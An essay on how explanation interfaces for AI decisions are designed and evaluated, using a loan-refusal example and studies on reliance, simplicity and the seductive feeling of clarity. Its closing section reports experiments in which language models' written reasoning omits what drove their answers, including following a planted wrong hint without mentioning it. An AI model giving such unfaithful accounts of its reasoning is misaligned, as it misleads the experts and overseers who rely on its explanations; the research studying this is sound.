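# Explaining AI decisions to experts: interface design, the psychology of explanation, and the use of user ratings

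## What an explanation interface shows, and how its effects are measured

Explainable AI is a field of research on how to show people why an AI system gave a particular answer. MYCIN, a research program from the early 1970s for diagnosing bloodstream infections, could already list the rules that had led to a diagnosis, because people had written those rules by hand. Most models now in use instead learn many numerical weights from data, and nobody can tell directly from the weights why a model gave an answer. Developers therefore often add a separate step that produces an account of the model's answer, called an after-the-fact explanation.

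Many of the people who read explanations of AI decisions are experts with a decision to make, such as a doctor looking at a scan or a credit officer reviewing a loan application. The explanation interface is the part of the tool that gives them an account of the reasons for the AI's answer. The expert may follow the AI or overrule it, and is responsible for the decision either way. *AI Reliance and Decision Quality* (Schoeffer, Jakubik and colleagues, 2025) uses the term "human-in-the-loop" for an expert in this position. The arrangement improves on the AI alone only if the human catches some of the AI's mistakes. *Does the Whole Exceed its Parts?* (Bansal, Wu and colleagues, 2020) describes the hope that explanations will help with this, because one that makes no sense will alert the expert to a possible mistake.

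### One loan application, explained in several ways

Suppose a bank's model puts an applicant's risk of default at 68%. The model recommends refusal for any risk above 50%, so the credit officer sees a recommendation to refuse. If the screen shows only that, with or without the model's confidence, the officer has prediction-only support. This is the natural baseline for judging any explanation, since an explanation is worth showing only if it adds something to the recommendation.

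A feature attribution splits the 68% into parts. It starts from a base rate of 20 points. This applicant's debt, at 45% of income, adds 25 points, two missed payments add 18, and being only eight months into a job adds 9. Savings subtract 4. The officer can see that debt weighed most. LIME, a widely used attribution method, calculates its numbers by fitting a simple linear model to the complex model's outputs for inputs close to the case. For images, a heat map shows the same information by colouring each region according to its influence on the prediction. If the bank's model had read a scanned bank statement, the strongest colour might lie over the missed payments.

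A counterfactual explanation gives a change that would have reversed the decision. If this applicant's debt were 30% of income, it would add 5 points instead of 25, bringing the risk to 48%, and the bank would grant the loan. An applicant can act on this explanation, but it leaves out the missed payments, so an officer who saw nothing else would not learn that they added 18 points.

In this example the two explanations fit together because changing the debt leaves the other contributions unchanged. In real models, inputs often interact, so the effect of debt may depend on savings, for example. Jacovi and Goldberg (2020), in *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems*, point out that heat maps and attributions assume that the parts of the input contribute independently of each other. Where that assumption fails, an officer cannot work out the effect of a change by adding and subtracting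 points from the list.

The interface could also show similar cases. The officer would see the files of earlier applicants with heavy debts and recent missed payments whom the model also rated as high risks. In *A Multidisciplinary Survey and Framework for Design and Evaluation of Explainable AI*, Mohseni, Zarei and Ragan (2020) sort explanations by the question they answer. Similar cases answer "what else?" by showing other inputs that lead to the same or a similar output. They warn that such examples can mislead when the training data cover the range of cases unevenly.

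Finally, the bank might use a language model that reads the application and writes out its reasoning before recommending a refusal. This text, called a chain-of-thought explanation, might go through the debt, then the missed payments, then the short time in the job, much as a colleague would. All of these explanations concern a single decision, which is mostly what an expert working on one case needs. Others describe a model as a whole.

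### Faithful and plausible

An explanation is faithful if it reflects what produced the model's answer, and plausible if it seems right to the reader. Jacovi and Goldberg complained that researchers often conflated the two. The loan example shows why the distinction matters.

Suppose a text generator trained on officers' own write-ups explains that the applicant has missed two payments and has held the job for only eight months, which points to an unsteady income. Most credit officers would find this plausible, but it is unfaithful because it omits the debt, which moved the score more than anything else. A lower debt would have got the applicant the loan. Now suppose that, because of a quirk in its data, another bank's model has learned to treat savings as raising the risk, and the attribution shows "savings, plus four". An officer would find this absurd, but it is faithful, and it is more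 useful than the generated explanation because it exposes a fault in the model.

A reader cannot tell which sort of explanation they are seeing by looking at it. As Jacovi and Goldberg argue, people who understood the model well enough to judge an explanation would not need it, so human judgement measures plausibility. Better decisions don't show which sort it is either. They imagine a system that highlights random content words in a text when its answer is right and random punctuation marks when its answer is wrong. Users would trust the nicer-looking highlights and make better decisions, even though the highlights would have nothing to do with how the model reached its answer.

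Tests of faithfulness have to use the model itself. One common test removes the inputs that an explanation ranks highest and runs the model again. If the bank's model gave nearly the same risk without the debt information, the 25 points would look doubtful. Such tests are proxies, and each relies on its own assumptions. *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026) calls faithfulness an open validation problem because results can vary across tasks and models. Jacovi and Goldberg doubt that any explanation will ever be strictly faithful, since every explanation simplifies. They would rather ask how faithful an explanation is for a given model or kind of case.

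Chain-of-thought explanations read so well that it is hard to avoid asking whether they describe how the model reached its answer. *State over Tokens* (2025) collects evidence that reasoning text can omit factors that affected the answer. The text may give a valid argument for the conclusion even though the model reached it another way.

### Counting the errors

An expert can make two kinds of mistake when deciding whether to accept an AI's answer. Overreliance is accepting a wrong answer, as when a loan officer follows the AI's advice and refuses someone who would have repaid. Underreliance is rejecting a correct one, as when the officer lends against the AI's advice and the borrower defaults.

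These labels are based on the outcome, which can be unfair in a single case. If the model's percentages are accurate, about a third of applicants with a 68% risk would repay, so an officer who refuses them all will have "overrelied" about a third of the time, even though each refusal was reasonable. The counts become informative over many cases.

Schoeffer and colleagues give a worked example of two explanation designs, here called interfaces A and B, added to an AI that is right in 70 of 100 yes-or-no decisions. People accept 30% of the AI's answers with A and 90% with B, but 60% of the final decisions are correct in both cases. The other figures in the table are calculated from these.

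| AI's answer | Expert's response | Result | Interface A | Interface B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Right | Accepts | Correct decision | 30 | 60 |
| Right | Rejects | Underreliance | 40 | 10 |
| Wrong | Accepts | Overreliance | 0 | 30 |
| Wrong | Rejects | Correct decision | 30 | 0 |
| | | **All correct decisions** | **60** | **60** |

With interface A, the experts catch all 30 of the AI's mistakes but reject 40 correct answers, while with interface B they catch none of the mistakes. The two interfaces would look equal in a study that reported only accuracy, but the difference matters to a bank that loses far more on a default than on a lost customer.

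Both interfaces also fall short of the AI on its own, which scores 70. The usual goal is complementary performance, meaning that the human and the AI together do better than either alone. For yes-or-no decisions the arithmetic is simple:

final accuracy = AI's accuracy + share of cases with a correct rejection − share of cases with a mistaken rejection

An expert who can reject the AI's decisions does better than the AI alone only if more than half of those rejections are correct. The more accurate the AI, the fewer rejections can be correct. When it is right 90% of the time, at most 10 rejections in 100 cases can be correct, so an expert who rejects more than 20 will do worse than the AI alone.

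Accuracy can also rise without anyone getting better at spotting errors. People who cannot tell the AI's right answers from its wrong ones, and who accept half of its answers, can expect to be correct half the time with the 70% AI. An interface that merely persuaded them to accept 90% would raise that to 66%. This matters for reading the older literature, because the AI alone did better than the team in each of the eight earlier experiments that Bansal and colleagues tabulated. On spotting fake hotel reviews, for instance, people scored 51.1%, the AI 87.0% and the two together 74.6%.

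Researchers measure overreliance in different ways. An officer who accepts a wrong answer from the AI may have been swayed by it, or might have made the same mistake unaided. To separate the two, many experiments have people decide alone first and then revise after seeing the AI's answer. *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance* (Raees and Papangelis, 2026) reviewed 22 studies and found this design in 20 of them. Suppose the AI is wrong in 30 cases, and an officer working alone makes the same mistake in 10 of them. In the other 20, the officer starts out right but switches to the AI's answer in 5. The officer has accepted 15 of 30 wrong answers, or 50%, but has abandoned a correct judgement in only 5 of 20, or 25%. A paper might report either figure as overreliance, so rates from different studies are often not comparable. The two-step design also differs from much real work, where the AI's answer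 is there from the start, and people who have already committed to an answer may cling to it.

The same review found that 20 of the 22 studies used lay people or crowd workers, so there is much less evidence about experts than the number of experiments suggests.

### Decisions, understanding and ratings

Reliance measures record what experts decide. Researchers also measure what people understand of the model, and what they say about it in ratings.

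The standard test of understanding is whether a person can predict the model's output. *Evaluating Explainable AI* (Hase and Bansal, 2020) used two versions of this test. In forward simulation, the person predicts the output for a new case, such as whether a bank's model would refuse another applicant. In counterfactual simulation, the person sees the output and the explanation for one case, then predicts the output if a detail of that case were changed, for example if the applicant had missed one payment instead of two.

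The explanation can give away the answer in such a test. Anyone who can add up an attribution to 68% knows that the answer is "refuse", so in the forward test Hase and Bansal explained some cases and asked about others. Participants first studied examples without explanations and made predictions, then saw explanations and predicted again. The change in their score measured what the explanations had added. Hase and Bansal also balanced the cases that the model got right and wrong, since otherwise a person could score well by guessing the true answer and ignoring the model. With 32 students and five explanation methods, they found few clear gains. LIME raised participants' accuracy by about 11 percentage points on tables of personal data, where the model predicted income, but showed no reliable benefit on film reviews.

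A good score here does not guarantee good decisions, because an officer might predict the bank's model's decisions perfectly and still not know which of its refusals are mistakes.

Ratings are the easiest measure to collect. After a case or at the end of a session, people rate how much they agree with a statement such as "I understand how the AI made this recommendation." This rating measures their sense of understanding, which people can have without actually understanding. Other items cover trust, helpfulness or preference.

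*Proxy Tasks and Subjective Measures Can Be Misleading in Evaluating Explainable AI* (Buçinca, Lin and colleagues, 2020) reports all three kinds of measurement on the same material. Online participants saw plates of food and were asked whether fat made up more than a certain share of the nutrients. One explanation design showed four similar plates, and the other listed the ingredients that the AI had recognised. When the task was to predict the AI's answer, people scored 64% with either design. A second group judged the plates themselves with the AI's help. When the AI was wrong, they gave the correct answer 63% of the time with similar plates and 48% with the ingredient list. Yet 63% of this group preferred the AI that listed ingredients, so a developer who chose by preference would have picked the design with which people missed more errors. The prediction test would have shown the developer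 no difference between the designs. The participants were crowd workers doing a simple task, and experts may behave differently.

Researchers disagree about how to present an AI's answer to an expert, including which explanation to show, if any, and at what point in the decision. They also disagree about how much clarity matters, since an explanation that people find clear may help them decide or may only make them surer of a wrong answer. A third disagreement is over how far to trust experts' ratings as evidence, since raters may favour an explanation because it agrees with what they already believe.

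## The case for explaining as people do

One way to present an AI's answer is to explain it as one person would explain a decision to another. The computer scientist Tim Miller (2017) argued for this in *Explanation in Artificial Intelligence*, drawing on a survey of more than 250 publications from philosophy, psychology and cognitive science. He thought that most AI researchers relied on their own intuitions about what makes a good explanation, and that people who know a model thoroughly are poorly placed to judge what will help someone who doesn't. In *Explainable AI*, Miller, Howe and Sonenberg (2017) reported a small check of the literature that supported his view. Of the 17 papers about explaining AI on the reading list of a workshop on the subject, 11 cited no research on how people explain things, and only one had based its method on such research.

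Miller drew four main findings from his survey. People ask why one thing happened rather than another. They expect one or two causes, rarely all of them. They find causes more satisfying than statistics. They explain things in conversation, so a good explanation depends on what the listener already knows. Miller has since proposed tools that make no recommendation, but many designers of explanation interfaces still start from these findings.

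### Why this and not that

Miller and colleagues argue that why-questions have a comparison behind them, even when nobody states it. Their example is the question of why Mr Jones opened the window. "Because he was hot" is a good answer if the questioner expected him to leave it shut, but not if they expected him to turn on the air conditioning, because being hot would explain that just as well. Philosophers call what happened the fact, and what the questioner expected instead the foil. A contrastive explanation cites a cause of the fact that has no counterpart in the case of the foil.

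Miller imagines a program that identifies small creatures in photographs. If a user asks why it labelled a picture as a spider rather than a beetle, the program should answer that the animal has eight legs and beetles have six. It doesn't need to mention eyes or wings. If the user asks why another picture shows a fly rather than a beetle, the program should cite the number of eyes, because both animals have six legs.

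This saves effort on both sides. The program doesn't have to account for everything behind its answer, and the user shows which part they don't understand by naming a foil. But people often just ask "why?", and the program has to guess the foil. Miller suggests falling back on the normal case, so that a tool that flags a patient for glaucoma would compare the patient with typical people who don't have it. The philosophers Van Bouwel and Weber disagree that there is always a foil. They hold that people who are merely curious want the whole causal story, and that contrastive questions come up when something surprises them. This objection does little to weaken Miller's view where experts are concerned, since they most need an explanation when the AI's answer isn't the one they expected.

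### A few causes, picked for the listener

Even a simple event has more causes than people want in an explanation. The psychologist Denis Hilton mapped over 20 events and 30 causes in a story of a few paragraphs about a fatal car accident. According to the experiments in Miller's survey, people shorten such lists in fairly regular ways. They favour unusual causes over conditions that are normally present. For example, they blame the loss of the space shuttle Challenger on faulty seals rather than on the oxygen in the air, although the explosion needed both. They also favour deliberate acts over accidents.

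Hilton's account of this is that explaining is a form of conversation. First someone works out what caused the event. Then they tell somebody else, choosing the causes that fill a gap in that person's knowledge. The telling follows the rules that the philosopher Paul Grice set out for cooperative talk:

- **Quality:** say only what you believe and have evidence for.
- **Quantity:** say as much as the other person needs, and no more.
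- **Relation:** keep to what is relevant.
- **Manner:** be clear, brief and orderly.

Miller argues that the rules apply to a chart as much as to speech.

Two of the experiments he describes show people following these rules, or expecting others to. Slugoski and colleagues gave participants a police report about George, who had assaulted someone in a school fight, and asked them to explain the assault to another person. Participants chose causes they thought the listener didn't know. If the listener already knew about George himself, they explained the assault by the circumstances of the fight.

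In the other experiment, Tetlock and Boettger asked people to predict a student's grades from his weekly hours of study. Irrelevant details about the student made the predictions less extreme, raising them if he studied for 3 hours and lowering them if he studied for 31. The effect disappeared in a follow-up where people were told that the details came at random from his history. They had apparently assumed that anything they were told must matter. A feature attribution that lists thirty inputs, most of them worth a fraction of a point, may likewise lead people to give too little weight to the two important ones.

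### When the simple story is the less likely one

Miller's finding about statistics is partly common sense. A student who asks why they got 50% in an exam won't be satisfied to hear that most of the class got about 50%. Miller also reports that people don't always find the most likely explanation the best, which is a bigger problem for anyone designing a decision tool.

The philosopher Paul Thagard proposed that people judge an explanation by its coherence, which includes how well it fits what they already believe. Other things being equal, they should also prefer explanations that involve fewer causes and cover more facts. Read and Marcus-Newhall tested this with a story about Cheryl, who was tired, had gained weight and had an upset stomach. People preferred to explain all three symptoms by pregnancy rather than by a separate cause for each. But Lombrozo (2007) pointed out in *Simplicity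 and probability in causal explanation* that one pregnancy may well be more probable than three separate causes occurring together, so people could just have been choosing the more probable explanation.

The psychologist Lombrozo separated simplicity from probability by asking students to explain an alien's two symptoms using invented diseases. One disease caused both symptoms, and two other diseases each caused a different one. The students chose the explanation they found most satisfying. When they had no information about how common the diseases were, 96% chose the single disease.

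In a second experiment, 144 students also learned how many of the planet's 750 aliens had each disease. In one version, 50 aliens had the disease that causes both symptoms, while 250 and 220 had the other two. If those two strike independently, about 73 aliens (250 × 220 ÷ 750) have both, which makes the pair about one and a half times as likely as the single disease. Even so, 61% chose the single disease. Lombrozo tried eight sets of numbers on groups of 18 students. The results for five of them were:

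| Likelihood of the pair, relative to the single disease | Students choosing the single disease |
|---|---|
| One fifteenth | 94% |
| 1.1 times | 89% |
| 1.5 times | 61% |
| 2 times | 67% |
| 10 times | 39% |

The groups are small, so the rise from 61% to 67% means little. Across all eight, the students weighed the numbers about right but acted as though the single disease had started out roughly four times as likely as the pair. By that estimate, the pair had to be about four times as probable before students were equally likely to choose either explanation. Poor arithmetic was not the reason, because when Lombrozo set a similar calculation as a maths problem, 69% got it right, and they were hardly more likely than the others to have chosen the pair. Vrantsidis and Lombrozo (2022) suggest that people may assume diseases are rare, so that having one is more likely than having two.

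The third experiment has the most worrying result for decision tools. 108 students watched the test results of individual aliens on a screen and later estimated how common each disease was. The single disease had a true frequency of about 7%. In the group for whom the pair was twice as likely as the single disease, students who had still chosen the single disease estimated its frequency at 19% on average, while those who had chosen the pair estimated 8%. The students who overestimated the single disease did not make this error for the other diseases, and Lombrozo concludes that committing to the simple explanation had probably distorted their view of the evidence.

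In the fourth experiment, Lombrozo went back to the version in which the pair was one and a half times as likely, and told participants that about 73 aliens had both diseases. Only 17% chose the single disease, compared with 61% before. When participants were asked for the "most likely" explanation without being given that figure, 46% chose the single disease, which was not reliably different from 61%. People do care about probabilities, then, if they are given the one they need and don't have to work it out. Miller's third finding is therefore no reason to leave such figures out of an interface.

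Later work suggests that the preference for simple explanations is less general than it first looked. *Causal Structure and Probability Information Modulate the Preference for Simple Explanations* reports a study of 544 adults in which the preference was strongest in cases like Lombrozo's, with two independent effects to explain. It was modest when there was a single effect, and it reversed under a third arrangement of causes. A refused loan is a single effect, so credit officers may be willing to hear more than one reason. *Explainable agency* (2024) cites earlier experiments in which people preferred more detailed explanations, even when they considered the details causally irrelevant.

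### The refused loan, step by step

The loan application with a 68% risk of default shows how to turn a list of contributions into an explanation of this kind, and what information is lost in doing so.

The first step is to find the foil. Suppose the officer asks why the model recommends refusal because it recommended lending to a similar applicant last week. The contributions for the two applicants, in percentage points, are:

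| | This applicant | Last week's applicant | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Base rate | 20 | 20 | 0 |
| Debt (45% or 30% of income) | +25 | +5 | 20 |
| Two missed payments | +18 | +18 | 0 |
| Time in job (eight months or four years) | +9 | +1 | 8 |
| Savings | −4 | −4 | 0 |
| **Risk of default** | **68** | **40** | **28** |

Choosing a foil already rules out other questions. An officer comparing the applicant with someone who had never missed a payment would need a different answer.

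Next, the explanation keeps only the differences between the applicants, which are debt and time in the job. It leaves out the missed payments because both applicants had them. But without the 18 points they added, this applicant's risk would be 50%, just low enough for the bank to grant the loan.

The third step is to select a cause. If this applicant had the same level of debt as last week's applicant, the risk would fall to 48% and the recommendation would change. Matching last week's applicant on time in the job would lower the risk only to 60%. Debt is therefore the better single cause, and the explanation leaves out the eight points for the short time in the job.

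Fourth, a cause replaces the numbers: "This applicant's debts are already high, which leaves less money for a new repayment." The officer no longer sees that the lower debt would have brought the applicant only two points under the limit, and so can't tell how close the decision is. The attribution shows that debt raised the score, but whoever wrote the sentence added the point about money for repayments. Miller would call that part a justification, because it explains why the decision is good without necessarily describing how the model reached it.

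Finally, the wording has to suit the listener. This officer typed in the debt figure and doesn't need to hear it again, so the useful part is the comparison, "Last week's applicant owed much less." That is true and answers the question, but a colleague who picked up the file tomorrow would learn very little from it, and the applicant would learn nothing about the missed payments.

### Trying it on users

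Lai, Zhang and colleagues (2023), in *Selective Explanations*, tested Miller's point about selection on an older, small language model that judged whether film reviews were positive or negative. They used LIME to highlight the ten words that had most influenced the model's judgment. These often included words such as "this" and "to", which readers would not take as signs of either. The researchers therefore asked people which words mattered in ten sample reviews, trained a second model to predict what people would consider relevant, and greyed out the other highlights.

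In their first study, 118 lay participants either gave this input themselves or saw the ordinary highlights. Those with selective explanations felt they understood the AI better and found it more useful, but they judged the reviews no more accurately. In the second study, with 161 people, the input came from a panel of earlier participants. On randomly chosen reviews, half of which the AI had got wrong, accuracy rose from 74.6% to 81.8% and overreliance fell from 44.4% to 31.5%. These figures imply that people accepted about 95% of the AI's correct answers, slightly more than before, so they had become better at spotting its errors, not just more sceptical. But the researchers again found no improvement on a fixed set of 20 reviews.

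The gain on the random reviews probably came from the panel's knowledge of English. Among reviews the AI had misjudged, the share of highlighted words pointing to the right answer rose from 35.9% to 43.5%. Readers were getting hints from other people about how to read the review. Such hints are useful, but they don't help readers understand the model better, and they work only where the people giving them know what matters.

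Other researchers have involved users earlier, in choosing the form of the explanation. In *EUCA*, Jin, Fan and colleagues (2021) drew up twelve forms that need no technical knowledge, including feature attributions, similar cases, counterfactual examples and decision rules. They had 32 lay people select and sort cards showing these forms for tasks in health, safety, finance and education. Existing methods can produce all twelve forms, and a design team can use the cards to sketch an interface with its users before anyone writes software. But card sorting shows only which explanations people want, and a rough prototype can't test whether those explanations help them catch AI errors because it contains none.

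Zytek and colleagues (2021) designed an interface, Sibyl, for child-welfare screeners, who decide which reports of possible abuse or neglect to investigate. After consulting the screeners, the team built Sibyl around feature attributions, which show how much each factor contributes to a case's risk score. This kind of explanation is closer to a full list than to Miller's one or two causes.

An ordinary counterfactual explanation gives the credit officer one figure, such as debt at 30% of income, while an interval counterfactual gives a range, such as any debt up to 31%. In a more recent experiment on contrast, Röber, Goedhart and colleagues (2026, *Improving Understanding and Trust in AI*) asked 236 people to estimate house prices with an AI's help. One group saw only the AI's prediction. The others also saw either feature importance scores, a single counterfactual or an interval counterfactual.

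Only the interval group estimated prices significantly better than the group without explanations. The differences between the explanation types were not significant, so Röber and colleagues go too far in calling intervals superior to the other explanations. No group did better at predicting the AI's estimates for new houses. People who had seen intervals were also more willing to let the AI decide for them. This was mostly sensible here, since people tended to make larger errors on their own, but the difference disappeared when the researchers hid three of the ten facts about each house.

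How much an explanation should include also depends on who is reading. In *Designing Effective Explainable AI* (Maathuis, Stalenhoef and colleagues, 2026), people ranked visual explanations of financial decisions. End-users preferred concise ones, such as a small set of rules or a plot of the risk beside similar cases. Compliance officers, developers and consultants often wanted fuller technical detail. These preferences don't show who would have decided better, but they fit the advice in *Beyond Technocratic XAI* (2025) to set the depth of an explanation by the reader's role.

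Giving different readers different explanations causes a problem when one reader has to pass the reasons on to another. At the bank, for example, "last week's applicant owed much less" would mean little to a customer who never saw that application. Doctors who have read an AI's explanation must often explain the decision to a patient, and *It's Not Just for Trust* (2026) treats this as a use that designers have neglected. Drawing on a case study of how people communicate a diagnosis, *AI Explanations as Boundary Objects* (2026) argues that such handovers fail when nobody has designed the explanation for them. It recommends that the parties agree on a shared vocabulary, and that researchers measure how much translation each handover takes and whether the people affected can contest the result.

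### Leaving out what matters

The main objection to explaining as people do is that the explanations people like may not tell them what they need to know. *The Challenge of Crafting Intelligible Intelligence* (2018) raises this objection in response to Lombrozo's results, and asks whether explanations should exploit people's limitations or protect people from them. Miller writes that if the goal is trust, simplicity and fit with prior beliefs could matter as much as likelihood, or more. He even allows that a less likely but more convincing explanation may be better when it leads people to act in some positive way. But trust is the wrong goal when the explanation is for a credit officer whose job includes catching the model's mistakes.

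Selecting for fit with prior beliefs could do the most harm. With the model that had wrongly learned to treat savings as raising the risk, a filter trained on officers' views of what is relevant would probably grey out "savings, plus four", the only visible sign of the fault. Lai and colleagues found a milder version of this problem. Participants who had to list relevant words from scratch came up with only about 11 each, mostly positive ones, and the filters trained on these lists often greyed out "best" and "like".

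An experiment described in Miller's own survey is also evidence against cutting explanations down heavily. Kulesza and colleagues varied how accurate and how complete the explanations of a song recommender were. People understood the system best when the explanations were both accurate and complete, and they liked accurate but incomplete explanations least.

Part of the reply is to select by a different rule. Lai and colleagues also describe selecting for abnormality, which puts what the user would find most surprising first, and they suggest it for finding faults in a model. People explain events this way too, by citing their unusual causes. This rule would move "savings, plus four" to the top of the list.

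An explanation can also have layers. The officer sees a sentence or two and can open the full list of contributions, a comparison with a different applicant or the change that would reverse the decision. Conversation already works this way. Miller's imaginary user hears that the animal in the picture has eight legs, then asks how the program counted them, how it knows that spiders have eight, and why it didn't answer "octopus". *Explanation for Whom?* proposes keeping a record of each decision, with answers to several such questions and a note of where those answers diverge. Lai and colleagues use a simple form of layering in their interface, which greys out some words. They considered hiding those words altogether, but warned that this would lose information about how the model works.

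Layers help only the people who open them. An officer may stop at the first sentence because they are busy or because it has given them a false sense of understanding. The first layer therefore has to include any factor that could have changed the decision by itself, even if it doesn't answer the officer's question. For the refused loan, those factors are the debt and the missed payments, which is still within the one or two causes that people expect to hear.

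## The case that clarity can mislead

An officer who closes a file after reading only the first sentence of an explanation often does so because the case feels clear. The philosopher Trout (2002) argues in *Scientific Explanation and the Sense of Understanding* that this feeling comes largely from overconfidence and hindsight, and is a poor guide to whether someone has understood. Nguyen (2021), also a philosopher, argues in *The Seductions of Clarity* that people use the feeling to decide when to stop thinking, so anything that easily produces it can make them stop too soon. If they are right, an interface that makes an AI's answers feel clear could leave experts less likely to find the AI's mistakes.

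### A feeling that false explanations also give

The history of science is full of satisfying explanations that were false. Galen thought that black bile caused melancholy. Ptolemy thought that the changing length of the day would make no sense unless the earth stood at the centre of the universe. Trout accepts that the feeling of satisfaction sometimes comes with very secure explanations, such as Darwin's account of the origin of species, but he argues that people who are wrong can feel it too, and that two well-documented biases help to produce it.

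Clear explanations can mislead through hindsight bias. Before President Nixon's trips to China and the Soviet Union in 1972, the psychologists Fischhoff and Beyth asked people how likely various outcomes were. Afterwards they asked the same people to recall their estimates. After three to six months, 84% showed hindsight bias, typically by overstating the odds they had given to events they believed had happened. Explanations also come after the event, so a credit officer who has already seen the recommendation to refuse a loan may read the reasons and feel that refusal was obvious all along.

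The other bias is overconfidence. Fischhoff, Slovic and Lichtenstein asked people about the most frequent causes of death and the odds that each of their answers was right. Answers given at odds of 100 to 1 should be right 99% of the time, but only 73% were. Even at odds between 10,000 and 1,000,000 to 1, people were right only 85% to 90% of the time. Physicists, economists and demographers are overconfident about their own subjects too, so Trout doesn't expect training to cure the bias. In one experiment he mentions, a strict programme of feedback removed it, but scientists seldom get feedback like that. Credit officers don't either, since they never find out whether the people they refused would have repaid.

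People can also understand something without feeling that they do. In experiments that Trout describes, listeners heard words spoken by several people over a few days. They later recognised words faster in those voices than in new ones, although they thought they had only been learning the words. Doctors may likewise be unaware of much of their skill at reading scans.

Trout advises judging an explanation by its accuracy, and checking that accuracy by some means other than the feeling of understanding. In *50 Years of Successful Predictive Modeling Should Be Enough*, Bishop and Trout point out that simple statistical rules predict at least as reliably as human experts on a very wide range of problems. Such a rule may predict well without offering any satisfying explanation.

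### How clarity ends an inquiry

Nguyen asks what people use the feeling for. His argument has five steps:

1. Nobody has time to investigate every question fully, so people need some way of telling that they have thought enough.
2. One signal they use is how clear things feel. Confusion prompts them to keep going, and clarity lets them move on.
3. The signal has to be imperfect. Making sure that one fully understood something would take the exhaustive investigation that the signal exists to save.
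4. So whatever produces the feeling without the understanding can end an inquiry before any flaws come to light.
5. The feeling alone is easier to produce than real understanding, because an account designed only to feel clear doesn't have to be true.

The text generator left the debt out of its explanation of a refused loan. An officer who found the explanation clear would have no reason to look further, and so would never discover the omission.

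Real understanding makes people quicker at sorting new cases, seeing connections and explaining things to others, and they enjoy this. Nguyen thinks a system of ideas can give the same enjoyment just by being easy to use. A conspiracy theory does this by explaining every event with one hidden plot, which also suits people's preference for simple explanations.

His other example is official statistics, such as the Human Development Index, which reduces a country's quality of life to one number. A feature attribution may have a similar appeal. "Debt, plus 25" looks exact, and the officer can check that the column adds up, but the 25 could still be wrong.

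The feeling of clarity can mislead people without anyone intending it. Nguyen compares this to an excellent pastry shop, which is a hostile environment for someone trying to eat healthily even though the baker means no harm. Similarly, a developer who kept whichever explanations users found clearest would be selecting for the feeling of clarity without meaning to mislead anyone.

Nguyen reads Trout as saying that people should largely ignore the feeling and rely on prediction and testing. He replies that this suits science, where a community can work on a question for generations, but not people who must decide today. Both have a point about decision tools. A bank choosing a model can test it on thousands of past loans, as Trout would want, but a loan officer with forty applications needs a quick way to decide which ones deserve a second look, and people naturally use clarity for that.

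Nguyen presents his account as a plausible hypothesis that needs more empirical work. Three older experiments each bear on part of it.

### Zips, brain scans and photocopiers

Rozenblit and Keil (2002), in *The Misunderstood Limits of Folk Science*, measured how much people overestimate their understanding. In their first study, 16 graduate students rated on a seven-point scale how well they understood a long list of devices and other phenomena. They then wrote step-by-step explanations of how a few of these worked, such as a zip, a flush toilet or a helicopter, and rated themselves again. Next they tried to answer a question that anyone with real understanding could answer, such as how a helicopter goes from hovering to flying forwards, and gave another rating. The average rating began near 4 and fell by roughly a point over these steps. A second study, with 33 undergraduates, found the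 same pattern, which Rozenblit and Keil called the illusion of explanatory depth.

Their later studies found that people judge their other kinds of knowledge more accurately. Ratings fell less when people had to name capital cities, and hardly at all for everyday procedures or the plots of films. One reason may be that people seldom have to explain a device from beginning to end, so they seldom discover that they can't. Rozenblit and Keil also suggested that people mistake what they can see in front of them for something they know. An explanation on a screen could have the same effect, since the officer can glance back at it.

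Weisberg, Keil and colleagues (2008), in *The Seductive Allure of Neuroscience Explanations*, tested whether irrelevant detail makes an explanation more satisfying. Participants read short descriptions of psychological findings, each followed by either a good explanation or a bad one that did little more than restate the finding. Some of the explanations also mentioned brain scans or brain regions in a way that added nothing to the argument. Participants rated how satisfying each explanation was, from −3 to +3. The average ratings from 81 people with no training in neuroscience were:

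| | Without neuroscience | With irrelevant neuroscience |
|---|---|---|
| Good explanation | 0.86 | 0.90 |
| Bad explanation | −0.73 | 0.16 |

The irrelevant neuroscience hardly affected ratings of the good explanations, but it raised the bad ones from unsatisfying to slightly satisfying. It also swayed 22 students on an introductory course in cognitive neuroscience, as much at the end of the term as at the start. It did not raise the ratings of 48 experts, who liked the good explanations less with the neuroscience added. In *The Seductive Allure Is a Reductive Allure* (2016), Hopkins, Weisberg and Taylor found that the effect extends beyond neuroscience, and that people in general prefer explanations that mention a more fundamental science, even when it is irrelevant.

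The third experiment concerns what people do. In *The Mindlessness of Ostensibly Thoughtful Action*, Langer, Blank and Chanowitz (1978) had someone approach 120 people at a university photocopier and ask to go first. Each request came with no reason, a real reason ("because I'm in a rush"), or an empty reason that was true of everyone in the queue ("because I have to make copies"). The favour counted as small if the asker had fewer pages to copy than the person at the machine.

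| Share who agreed | No reason | Empty reason | Real reason |
|---|---|---|---|
| Small favour | 60% | 93% | 94% |
| Large favour | 24% | 24% | 42% |

The empty reason worked as well as the real one for a small favour, but for a large favour it worked no better than giving no reason, apparently because people then paid attention to its content. Popular accounts of the experiment often leave out the result for large favours. The groups were also small, so the jump from 60% to 93% was only from 9 people out of 15 to 14. In a partial replication, *Mindlessness or Mindfulness?* (1985), Folkes found that people considered the content of the reason even for small favours.

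On this evidence, empty reasons should be fairly unlikely to persuade an expert making a weighty decision. Routine decisions are more of a concern, because approving the fortieth loan of the day may feel more like a small favour.

### Fluent text, faithful or not

People often hesitate or get muddled when they explain something they don't understand, which can alert the listener. A language model can write equally smooth reasons for a right answer and a wrong one, so a reader may get no such warning when the answer is wrong.

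*Faithful or Just Plausible?* (Afolabi, Afolabi and colleagues, 2026) tested whether the reasons models give for their answers are faithful. It used 100 multiple-choice medical questions and three commercial models from 2025, ChatGPT-5, Claude 4.1 Opus and Gemini Pro 2.5, all of which now have successors. Each model answered in up to five steps and quoted the part of the question that each step relied on. The researchers then blanked out the text quoted for one step at a time and asked again. The answer changed only about 10% of the time.

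In another test, they added a hint to the question, saying that a wrong option was correct. The models chose that option in 74% to 85% of cases, and their accuracy fell by 65 to 74 percentage points. ChatGPT and Gemini almost never mentioned the hint in their explanations, while Claude mentioned it about half the time. A doctor reading an explanation that left out the hint would have seen medical reasons for an answer that came from the hint.

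A third test was more reassuring. The researchers gave the models three worked examples in which the correct answer was always option B. This pattern had swayed older models but had little effect on these.

In *Right Answer, Wrong Reason*, Bolla, Purkayastha and Nandi (2026) ran a similar removal test on six models, none of them a current leading one, using 150 medical questions. Each model named the clinical concepts behind its answer, and the researchers deleted them from the question one at a time. Only 23.3% of the deletions changed the answer. The share was 21% for correct answers and 40% for incorrect ones. Bolla and colleagues take this as a sign that models often reach correct answers by shortcuts and justify them afterwards.

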